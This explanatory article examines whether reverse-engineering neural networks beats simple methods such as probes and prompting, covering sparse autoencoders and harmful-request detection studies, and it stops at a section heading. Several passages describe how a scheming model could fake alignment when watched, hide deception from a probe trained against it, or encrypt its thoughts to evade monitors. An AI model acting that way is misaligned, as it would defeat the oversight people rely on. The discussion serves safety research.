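# Does fully reverse-engineering neural networks pay off only where simple methods fail?

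## Reverse-engineering and the simple methods it competes with

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the procedure that a network follows. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training process, and training then adjusts up to billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers can build a capable system without knowing why those particular numbers work.

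*Ambitious reverse-engineering* is the attempt to explain all or nearly all of how a network computes its outputs in terms of its internal parts. It is the most demanding programme in the field, and it competes with *simple baselines*, which are standard, low-effort methods that researchers can try first, such as asking the model a question or fitting a small classifier to its internal state. The baselines perform better on many of today's tasks, but researchers disagree about whether that will last.

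### Features, superposition and circuits

A network's *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the network. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each input. A language model splits text into short pieces, and at every layer it has a list of activations for each piece, often thousands of numbers long. The model uses its weights to compute each layer's lists from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next piece of text. *White-box* methods use weights or activations, while *black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs.

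A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of a thousand marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers speak of *directions* among the activations. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction, and that the activations lie further along it when the feature is stronger. Both the definition and the assumption are tentative. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature without settling firmly on any, and Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some concepts have no direction of their own.

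Reverse-engineering would be much easier if each neuron (roughly, one position in the list) stood for one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, the network kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activity along one direction also registers faintly along its neighbours.

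*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller case, in which two features share a single number, equal to the first feature minus the second. The number is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in only one input in 10,000, so a method that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly. A linear formula can account for at most half of the variation in either one. A poor score from a linear method therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

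Features describe what a network represents. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a given behaviour. They judge that claim by its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. One common test replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with their average values and checks whether the behaviour survives. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a well-known 2022 circuit for finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. It contained over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), each with 64 channels, and left a whole class of other components unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and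 neurons. Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models to have simple circuits instead of taking an existing model apart.

### What a complete explanation would deliver

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. They say someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. These mechanisms can be strange. For example, one small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

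Partial explanations can already help with prediction and control. A complete explanation would also provide assurance that something is absent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda describes the traditional hope as reverse-engineering a model so fully that one can "say for sure there's no deception there". Any unexplained part would weaken that assurance, because it might contain the deception. A commenter on Gao's post thought this made the goal unattainable, because a person would have to take in all the detail of the model to rule out hidden structure everywhere, which no one can do.

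### The simple methods

Three of the black-box methods are simple. *Prompting* means asking the model questions, or changing its instructions and watching what happens. Investigators can also *read the reasoning* that many models write out before they answer. *Random sampling* means running the model many times on inputs of a chosen kind and counting the outputs of interest. It works poorly for rare events. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, a sample of 10,000 runs will almost certainly not include it.

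A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer holds only two activations, and that four requests with known labels produce these values:

| Request | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | (3, 1) | 3 |
| harmful | (2, 0) | 2 |
| harmless | (1, 2) | −2 |
| harmless | (0, 1) | −3 |

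The harmful requests average (2.5, 0.5) and the harmless ones (0.5, 1.5). The difference between the averages is (2, −1), and this direction can serve as the probe. The score is twice the first activation, minus the second, minus 2. Subtracting 2 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. A new request with activations (2.5, 2) scores 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the probe flags it as harmful. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations, though the direction usually comes from a standard fitting procedure instead of the averages. Running them takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

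A probe's good score shows that information can be read from a network, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe probes on an untrained chess-playing network with random weights. The probes still scored 0.89 out of 1 at detecting whether a player could castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the game record.

A *steering vector*, unlike a probe, changes the model's behaviour. It is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs. The quickest way to make one is from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as Nanda's example of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Suppose the first prompt produces activations of (4, 1) at some layer and the second produces (1, 2). The difference, (3, −1), is the steering vector. If the model later reaches activations of (5, 0) in a real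 evaluation, subtracting the vector gives (2, 1), and the remaining layers continue from there, making the model less likely to treat the conversation as a test. Subtracting half the vector would have a weaker effect. The vector also contains every other difference between the two prompts, so researchers need to check whether the intended concept caused any change in behaviour.

Both methods require someone to name the concept in advance.

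### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known reverse-engineering tool, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), is designed to work without that. It is a second network trained to express activations as a combination of a few units, called *latents*, from a large set. One SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, has 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers. The latents serve as candidate features, so if the features outnumber the dimensions, as in superposition, the latents must too.

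The SAE's encoder takes the activations *h* and computes a strength for every latent, *z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*), where *U* and *b* are learned numbers and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder adds up one direction per active latent, weighted by the latent's strength, to get a reconstruction *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*. Training uses no labels. It pushes the reconstruction towards the original activations and limits how many latents may be active. Afterwards a researcher, or another language model, looks at the texts on which a latent is active and proposes a meaning for it.

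An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. When OpenAI researchers put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Larger SAEs do better, but the improvement may have a limit. A curve fitted to SAEs of increasing size for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B levels off with about 19% of the variation unexplained. Shi and colleagues caution that this figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and doesn't prove that such a limit exists.

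A latent may also fail to match a feature of the network. In one SAE, a latent activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. The training objective favours such gaps because it penalises one active latent less than two.

Even with better reconstruction, latents would not explain how the network computes. They are directions in its activations, and the weights determine how one layer's activations produce the next. Knowing that latents for French and legal language were both active, for example, does not explain how the next layer combined them. *Transcoders*, a variant that imitates how a layer turns its input into its output, partly address this problem. Anthropic researchers used transcoders spanning several layers to study an 18-layer model, but 39% of the influence they traced from input to output still ran through the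 part that the transcoders left unexplained.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. A successful probe supports one of the weaker claims, that the activations carry the information and a linear formula can read it. An SAE reconstruction that leaves the model's behaviour intact supports a stronger claim. The strongest claims need an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was never fitted to, and complete reverse-engineering would need accounts this strong for nearly everything the network does. So when an SAE loses to a probe, the result counts against a tool that reverse-engineers built and had high hopes for. It is much weaker evidence about what a complete explanation could do, because nobody has one for a large model.

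### The change of direction at Google DeepMind

The disagreement over the two approaches became public on 1 December 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team announced that over the past year it had moved from complete reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with progress on complete reverse-engineering, including its own, and its SAEs had fallen short on practical tests. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

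The team now starts from a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models chosen because success on it should predict success on the real goal. Under its rule of "method minimalism", researchers first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning, and turn to more complex methods only when those have failed. The team says it would welcome a complex method that verifiably works. It regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and thinks it should be judged by results on tasks rather than by falling reconstruction error. In its view, SAEs don't count as reverse-engineering, because their error is too large and they concern representations rather than mechanisms. Nanda says they are still useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

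Gao replied four days later, stressing that the opinion was personal and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao argues that full understanding is the right goal because it can distinguish explanations that look alike from outside, and because its lessons are more likely to carry over to very different future models. Gao cites the shrinking circuits as evidence of progress but grants that full understanding may be impossible.

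Both sides accept that simple methods are useful now. The Google DeepMind team thinks success on current models is one of the best available guides to what will work on later ones. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to eventually fail, and thinks that people who don't know why a method works will have no idea when it will fail.

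## The argument for complete understanding, step by step

Gao's expectation that simple methods will eventually fail is one step in a longer argument, which makes three claims:

1. Where a simple method works, reverse-engineering adds little.
2. In future models, simple methods will fail on behaviour that matters, because that behaviour will be rare, adversarial or deceptive.
3. Reverse-engineering will succeed on that behaviour, and early enough to help.

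The first two claims don't entail the third. If the quick tests for a disease all miss early cases, a slow and expensive test might miss them too. People often argue from the weakness of simple methods straight to the need for reverse-engineering, without showing that reverse-engineering would do better. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He thinks neither approach is highly reliable and would use interpretability as one of several safeguards.

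### How well supported each claim is

Few people dispute that reverse-engineering adds little where a simple method works. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. But researchers only know that a method works on the kinds of input they have tried. A probe that catches 99 of 100 harmful requests in a test might miss most requests written in an unusual style, and researchers couldn't tell this from the test score.

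The claim that simple methods will fail combines several problems, which affect different methods. Random sampling misses rare behaviour. Any fixed classifier, including a probe, is vulnerable to adversaries who search for inputs that get past it. Deception undermines methods that rely on what the model writes, such as asking it questions or reading its reasoning. A probe reads activations, so a model that lies in its answers does not automatically fool the probe, and the claim that probes will fail on deceptive models needs a further argument.

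It is also uncertain how common deceptive models will be. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the danger plausible enough to work on, but knows of no compelling argument that training produces deceptive models by default. One reason, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, is that developers currently run reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks that last a week at most. Models trained this way should learn to pursue short-term reward and have less reason to develop ambitious long-range goals. This doubt applies only to deception, because rare and adversarial failures can occur in a model with no long-range goals.

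The claim that reverse-engineering will succeed has the least support. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, described the hope behind it in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wants to be able to say that "a model will never lie". Machine learning tests normally estimate averages, such as how often a model lies over some distribution of inputs, whereas "never" covers every possible input, including those unlike any in the test. A model that lies on one input in 10,000 on average could still lie when it matters. Nobody can check every input, but Olah hopes that researchers could go through a complete set of features instead, and so draw conclusions about all of the model's behaviour.

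Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. It requires a solution to superposition and methods that scale to large models, and he thinks there is a significant chance it won't work. Nanda has since become more pessimistic. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable, and says this has changed. That precedent is encouraging, but partial explanations were enough to overturn the old view, and showing that a model will never do something requires far more.

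### Gao's two reasons

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao's first reason for wanting full understanding anyway is that it can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour. A model that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may be *scheming*, pretending to share those aims while pursuing others. Both hypotheses predict good behaviour whenever the model believes someone is watching, so more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart, but the computation behind the behaviour should differ.

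Gao compares this to two ways of finding a bug in software. A programmer can add lines that print a variable's value at chosen points, run the program, read the output and try again. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. The programmer can instead use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its state directly. In Gao's experience, people who switch to a debugger suddenly find that they had been making several wrong assumptions.

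Olah gives an example of the same problem inside a network. Image classifiers often contain a feature for dog heads. The layer just before it has features for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe on that earlier layer will therefore appear to find a dog-head detector, although the network doesn't form one until the next layer. Tracing how the weights connect the two layers can show where the detector is, which the probe's score can't. Olah thinks this makes mechanisms a foundation for the whole field, because researchers could do most of their work at a higher level, as programmers do, and check a doubtful claim by reducing it to circuits.

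Gao's other reason is that someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes in future models would break it, and may get a warning before it fails. For example, a steering vector might make a model less likely to treat conversations as tests. A developer who knew which later parts of the network respond to the vector could check whether the next model still had them, rather than waiting for the vector to stop working. Gao contrasts this kind of understanding with changing vaguely relevant settings in a broken program until it runs again, a repair that can stop working at any time.

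Olah draws a parallel with physics. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning individual molecules, and it works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Predicting that exception requires a finer-grained theory. So far, interpretability has produced few predictions of this kind. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay well known in the field by late 2023, objects that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain results after the fact and that it had shown little predictive value. This is a fair criticism of the record up to then, though no one had the complete explanations that Gao has in mind.

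Both of Gao's reasons concern how valuable complete understanding would be, not whether anyone will achieve it. Gao expects it to be achieved because of recent progress with sparse circuits and a belief that the field can measure its progress well.

### Training against a signal can hide it

A commenter on Gao's post supplied the missing argument that probes, too, will fail on deceptive models. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. The commenter thinks all such methods may work only up to a point, because using the signal rewards the model for hiding it.

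For example, suppose a probe for deception uses the same formula as the earlier probe for harmful requests (twice the first activation, minus the second, minus 2) and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. A deceptive answer produces activations of (3, 1), which score 3. The developers penalise the model in training whenever the alarm sounds. Training might remove the deception, as they intend, or it might raise the second activation to 5, so that the score becomes 6 − 5 − 2 = −1. If the later layers use only the first activation to compose the answer, the model is as deceptive as before, but the probe no longer detects it.

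Developers can slow this process. The commenter suggests using the signal to choose between training methods and keeping it out of the training objective. That reduces the pressure on the model but doesn't remove it. Developers who try fifty methods and keep the one that triggers the fewest alarms may end up with a model that is better at evading the probe. A probe that only monitors a finished model creates no such pressure, unless developers respond to its alarms by retraining.

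The commenter expects complete understanding to be capable of much more than simple methods. It would help developers find and fix the root causes of problems, and it might also be harder to evade. The second advantage is less plausible, because if developers penalise a circuit that produces deception, training may build another that does the same job. A complete explanation of the retrained network would reveal the new circuit, but someone would have to produce a new explanation after every round of retraining.

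Another commenter raised a more extreme possibility, that a model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late. A probe that looks for a recognisable direction would miss these thoughts. But the network would have to decrypt a thought somewhere to act on it, and in principle a complete explanation would include that step, while a partial one could easily leave it out.

The ceiling argument thus gives much more reason to think that simple methods will fail than that reverse-engineering will arrive in time. The commenter thinks success in time is plausible because some research programmes are reasonably promising, there may be more than a few years left, and AI systems may be able to do much of the work. "Promising" means that a programme could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

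### Why full understanding may be out of reach

The commenter who called full understanding unattainable considered three things it could mean. The most demanding is that some person can answer any question about the model, which is impossible because no one can hold all the detail a model absorbs from its training data.

A weaker version, which seems more manageable, lets the person look up whatever details each question requires. But hidden structure elsewhere in the network could still make the answer wrong. Suppose someone asks whether a model ever gives dangerous medical advice, and finds the circuit that normally produces safe advice. A different circuit might override it whenever a question mentions a particular drug. To rule that out, the person would have to account for the rest of the network, which brings back the original problem.

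In the weakest version, the goal is no longer proof but answers that are much more robust than simple methods can provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but sees two practical obstacles, self-repair and negative heads. *Self-repair* means that when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts change to compensate. A *negative head* is an attention head that lowers the score of an answer that other parts raise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a negative head responds by subtracting 3, for a total of 2. If a researcher removes the first head to measure its importance, the negative head has nothing to counteract and contributes 0. The total falls from 2 to 0, so the measured effect is 2, although the head was contributing 5. Intervening on parts is the standard way to test an explanation, so this problem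 affects approximate answers as well as perfect ones.

The commenter also asked why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious. Gao's post defends full understanding with an analogy about debugging, but a research programme designed for debugging would look quite different. The commenter still likes most of the research labelled ambitious, and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to carry over to very different systems, but objects to justifying it by an end state that is probably impossible.

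*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a related worry, that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them will too, until they are useless to us. It replies that biologists aren't discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can indeed read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do. But better access to the parts doesn't make the explanation shorter. Biology has also been useful without ever proving that an organism contains no unknown mechanism, whereas ruling out deception in a network requires that kind of proof, or something close to it.

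There might also be no single explanation to find. A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether separate mechanistic explanations, each valid for a small region of the data, could cover all the relevant inputs without combining into a global one. It would then be hard to establish for a safety case that the regions cover everything, and a rare failure could occur in a gap between them.

### The view that only very ambitious success would be useful

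Two years before Gao's post, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought that reverse-engineering would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all, and that it was nowhere near achieving them. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) records a long debate on this, in which Nanda defended the field.

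Greenblatt's standard was an explanation that accounts for about 99% of a large model's performance. Researchers measure performance by *loss*, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crude predictor based only on how common each word is has a loss of 7.0, a weak model has a loss of 2.1 and a strong model has a loss of 2.0. If researchers replace the strong model with their explanation of it and get a loss of 2.1, they have recovered 4.9 of the 5.0 points between the crude predictor and the strong model, or 98%. But the explanation performs no better than the weak model, so it could omit everything that makes the strong model more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

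Greenblatt estimated, though he said he should check the figures, that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would perform only about as well as GPT-3.5, its predecessor. Nanda found the point compelling but had two replies. First, much of the difference that matters for safety might lie in a few places where only the stronger model gets something right, so an explanation could capture those places and still have a modest overall score. Second, removing parts of a network disturbs the rest of it, so some of the missing performance may come from clumsy tests rather than a bad explanation. The sceptics didn't accept the second reply, because a large error could equally mean that the explanation is wrong.

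Nanda's best example at the time was one attention head in GPT-2 Small, which his students explained as suppressing copies of earlier text. Their explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Even for a single component of a small model, both figures are well short of complete. Nanda admitted that he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99%, and he agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need something like 99.9%.

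Greenblatt argued that even a complete explanation might not be enough for that purpose. If researchers turned a model into an enormous program in which every variable had a clear meaning, they could understand each part and still miss a scheme that emerged from interactions among thousands of parts. He doubted that evidence from reverse-engineering, even if the field went well, would change his odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten. A full tenfold change would lower a 20% suspicion (odds of 1 to 4) to about 2.4% (1 to 40), which is a useful reduction but still leaves some doubt.

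Finding deception could be much easier than ruling it out. A researcher who located the relevant mechanism might use it to construct an input on which the model openly tries to take control, and one convincing example would be enough. For this task, though, reverse-engineering competes with other methods that use activations. One participant in the dialogue suggested watching for activity in neurons associated with murder and deception while the model answers an innocent question. Another replied that a probe trained to detect those things would probably work better.

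Greenblatt considered several ways the field might be useful without reaching 99%. Researchers could explain only the parts that matter for safety, but he thought it would be hard to understand those parts well without understanding the others. They could also rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour without explaining most of the model, as people can to some degree by reading its written reasoning. He saw no particular reason why the unexplained remainder would be harmless, but he wanted someone to test the idea.

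John Wentworth, another researcher, proposed a version of this in the comments. He would look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the computation. Once researchers know those variables, they can ignore everything else that might have influenced that part, even if they don't know how the influence works. Wentworth agreed that this needs precision of around 99%. Shah replied that circuits research already looks for such sets but doesn't reach 99% even for pieces of behaviour.

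The argument for a 99% bar is strong when the aim is to establish that something is absent, but weaker when the aim is to find the cause of a known problem, because a partial explanation may be enough for that. Nanda made this point at the start of the dialogue. For the same reason, a useful partial result doesn't show that complete understanding is achievable.

### What to ask of each case

Greenblatt and Shlegeris didn't want the research to stop. They were willing to subsidise it for a while, as a government might support a young industry, so long as researchers eventually made a serious comparison with other methods. Could they have learned the same thing by playing with the model, or by fitting a probe? Their challenge and the gap in the argument suggest three questions for any case:

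- Did the simple method fail, after researchers had made a real effort to get it to work?
- Did a deeper method succeed on the same problem?
- Did anyone test complete understanding, or only a tool from that tradition?

When a simple method works, that supports the view that reverse-engineering adds little in that case. A simple method's failure is evidence for the prediction about future models, at least for failures of that kind. Only the success of a deeper method can support the claim that reverse-engineering will replace simple methods.

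Artificial test cases complicate the comparison. To check whether a method can detect scheming, researchers can build a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected two problems with this. If the builders are limited to simple training methods, the flaw may be much easier to find than a natural one. If they can use any method, they can design the flaw to defeat the tool being tested, even though that tool might have caught a real schemer.

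The question about complete understanding matters because a tool can produce readable results without revealing the mechanism. Lucius Bushnaq illustrated this in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* with an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws shapes from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". They would look like a success, but that half of the network doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. It would draw a unicorn if given the right fifty numbers, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that a language model has a vast number of different tasks and performs roughly one at a time, so an SAE's sparse latents suit it better than they suit the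 animal network. Researchers have to test which description is closer to the truth for a given model.

The same caution applies to tools that do well. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of the pragmatic approach, describes it as a learned interface that may be useful without being a mechanistic explanation. An oracle could beat every simple baseline on a task and still leave its users unable to explain how the other model computed its outputs.

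## Detecting harmful requests

Developers want to know when a user is asking a model for help with something harmful, even if the user has disguised the request. New disguises keep appearing, so a detector has to work *out of distribution*, on inputs unlike its training data. Defenders of reverse-engineering expect simple methods to fail on such inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They compared an ordinary linear probe with probes built from SAE latents, and had predicted that the latents would do better out of distribution.

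An ordinary probe is *dense*, meaning it gives a weight to every activation in a layer. It can therefore rely on *spurious correlations*, patterns that accompany harmful requests in the training data but not elsewhere. In an early version of the team's data, for instance, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. The team noticed this by inspecting SAE latents and cleaned the data for all the methods. A *sparse* probe uses only a few latents. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe is less likely to rely on accidental cues and should keep working when the data change.

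### The test at Google DeepMind

The probes had to detect harmful intent, whether or not the model went on to refuse. They read activations from layer 20 of the chat-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 similar ones for validation and 3,850 from different prompt collections for the out-of-distribution test. Some of the test prompts look toxic but are harmless.

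The team also disguised many of the prompts. Some disguises wrapped a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safety training, such as a role-play. Others made an alarming text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A detector that relied on alarming words would miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. The team used four disguises of the first kind and two of the second in training, and kept two more of each for the out-of-distribution test.

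The dense probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Guessing would give 0.5. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on the validation set but were distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what was predicted.

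The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had trained them on general text rather than on conversations with a chat model. Further training on chat data helped but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. SAEs trained from scratch on chat data did no better.

In another experiment, the team removed the restriction to a few latents by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which combines all the active latents. Compared with a probe on the original activations, this probe scored only 0.0018 lower on the validation set. Out of distribution it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE was trained further on chat data. Using too few latents can't explain this loss. Most likely, the SAE's reconstruction error contained information that the probe on the original activations used to recognise harmful intent under new disguises.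 The loss barely showed on the validation set because the cues that survived in the reconstruction were good enough for familiar prompts.

That result is bad for SAEs, but a defender of complete understanding could also cite it. The small remainder that SAEs leave unexplained hardly matters on ordinary inputs but matters much more on unusual ones.

### More tasks and stronger baselines

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was grammatical or whether a headline had run on the front page. They tested whether a practitioner who chooses among five standard methods by their performance on validation data would get better test results with SAE probes as an added option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would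 have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

The researchers had expected this, because an SAE loses some information. They hoped that its latents would make up for the loss when an ordinary probe had trouble learning, so they created four difficult conditions:

| Condition | How the researchers created it |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples, rising to 1,024 |
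| Imbalance | One class made up between 5% and 95% of the examples |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong |
| Shifted data | In eight tasks, test examples differed in kind, for example in language |

SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of them. One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a latent can fail. One latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. An English speaker reading the texts that activated this latent would reasonably, but wrongly, have labelled it "mentions of living rooms".

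Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked for a strong baseline. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets only because the researchers had picked the winner by its test score. When they chose a method using validation data, as a practitioner would, they couldn't reliably identify the better one.

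SAE probes also appeared to win more often when they combined information across a whole text. Most of the probes read activations only at the last position. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last position. Taking the highest value of each raw activation works poorly, because a single activation rarely has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each position. When they added it to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

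They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations better, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant.

### What the failed prediction tested

Smith and colleagues considered several possible reasons for their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not provide a good sparse probe. The model might have the relevant concepts, but the SAE might have learned them badly or missed them. Or the SAE might have represented spurious patterns just as well as genuine ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick out the genuine ones. The team guessed that several of these were true, and became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe.

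In the comments, interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He said that hypothesis could be false even if an SAE had broken down the activations perfectly. A member of the team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

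Another commenter thought the test used the wrong concept. A model's own concept of harm might overlap heavily with the human one without matching it exactly. A dense probe learns to match the human labels, while an SAE might find the concept the model uses. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would be a better test of reverse-engineering, but it wouldn't help a developer who needs to enforce a human definition of harm.

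A synthetic benchmark avoids this difficulty because its designers choose the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested how well methods detect these features using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. Some gap is unsurprising because the probes had labels and the SAEs didn't. But a mismatch between human and model concepts can't explain this gap, which makes it more likely that flaws in the SAEs also contribute to the gap in real models.

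Marks would accept a different test as fair, one where people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the shifted tasks, with a language model judging which of eight latents were relevant. Removing the less relevant ones raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the probe for the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, but three tasks are too few to settle whether the approach works.

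### A counterexample from personal information

The clearest success for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by Nam Nguyen and colleagues, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't train on real messages, so they trained their detectors on artificial ones and tested them on real customer data, which had more varied formats and lengths.

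The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running alongside the main one. SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on the raw activations, and their performance fell less when moving from artificial to real data. They also beat attention probes, the type of baseline that had removed much of the SAE advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' work. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

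The researchers were surprised that the SAE probes won and offered several explanations. The shift from artificial to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. Their SAE had only 8 latents per activation, while most earlier ones had 32, and they think larger SAEs may split concepts too finely to generalise well from a small dataset. The task also required a decision about every word or part of a word, rather than one per prompt. Many of the messages were in Japanese, and on artificial data in English alone, the SAE probes did not beat the ordinary ones. Goodfire had trained its SAE on both languages, which may have protected it from the kind of failure seen with "living room".

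This is evidence that an SAE can make a probe more robust, but it doesn't support the Google DeepMind team's prediction, which concerned a few latents that a person could inspect. Goodfire gave the SAE's output to a *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and did not publish its analysis of which latents mattered. An ordinary alternative, a smaller language model trained directly for the task, equalled the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. The report describes one company's own product on private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

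Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 51% when prompted to find the personal information, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but cost 10 to 500 times as much. White-box methods were useful here, although none of them involved reverse-engineering the model.

The design of an ordinary probe can make just as large a difference. *Speculative Probing*, a paper from August 2026, inserted personal information into long documents and trained probes to detect it. A probe that received a single summary of each document was right 72% of the time, while two designs that used information from individual positions made no errors on 100 test documents. The paper used neither SAEs nor real customer data, so it doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, but it does show why beating one weak probe is little evidence that a method outperforms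 probes in general.

### Harms and combinations missing from the training data

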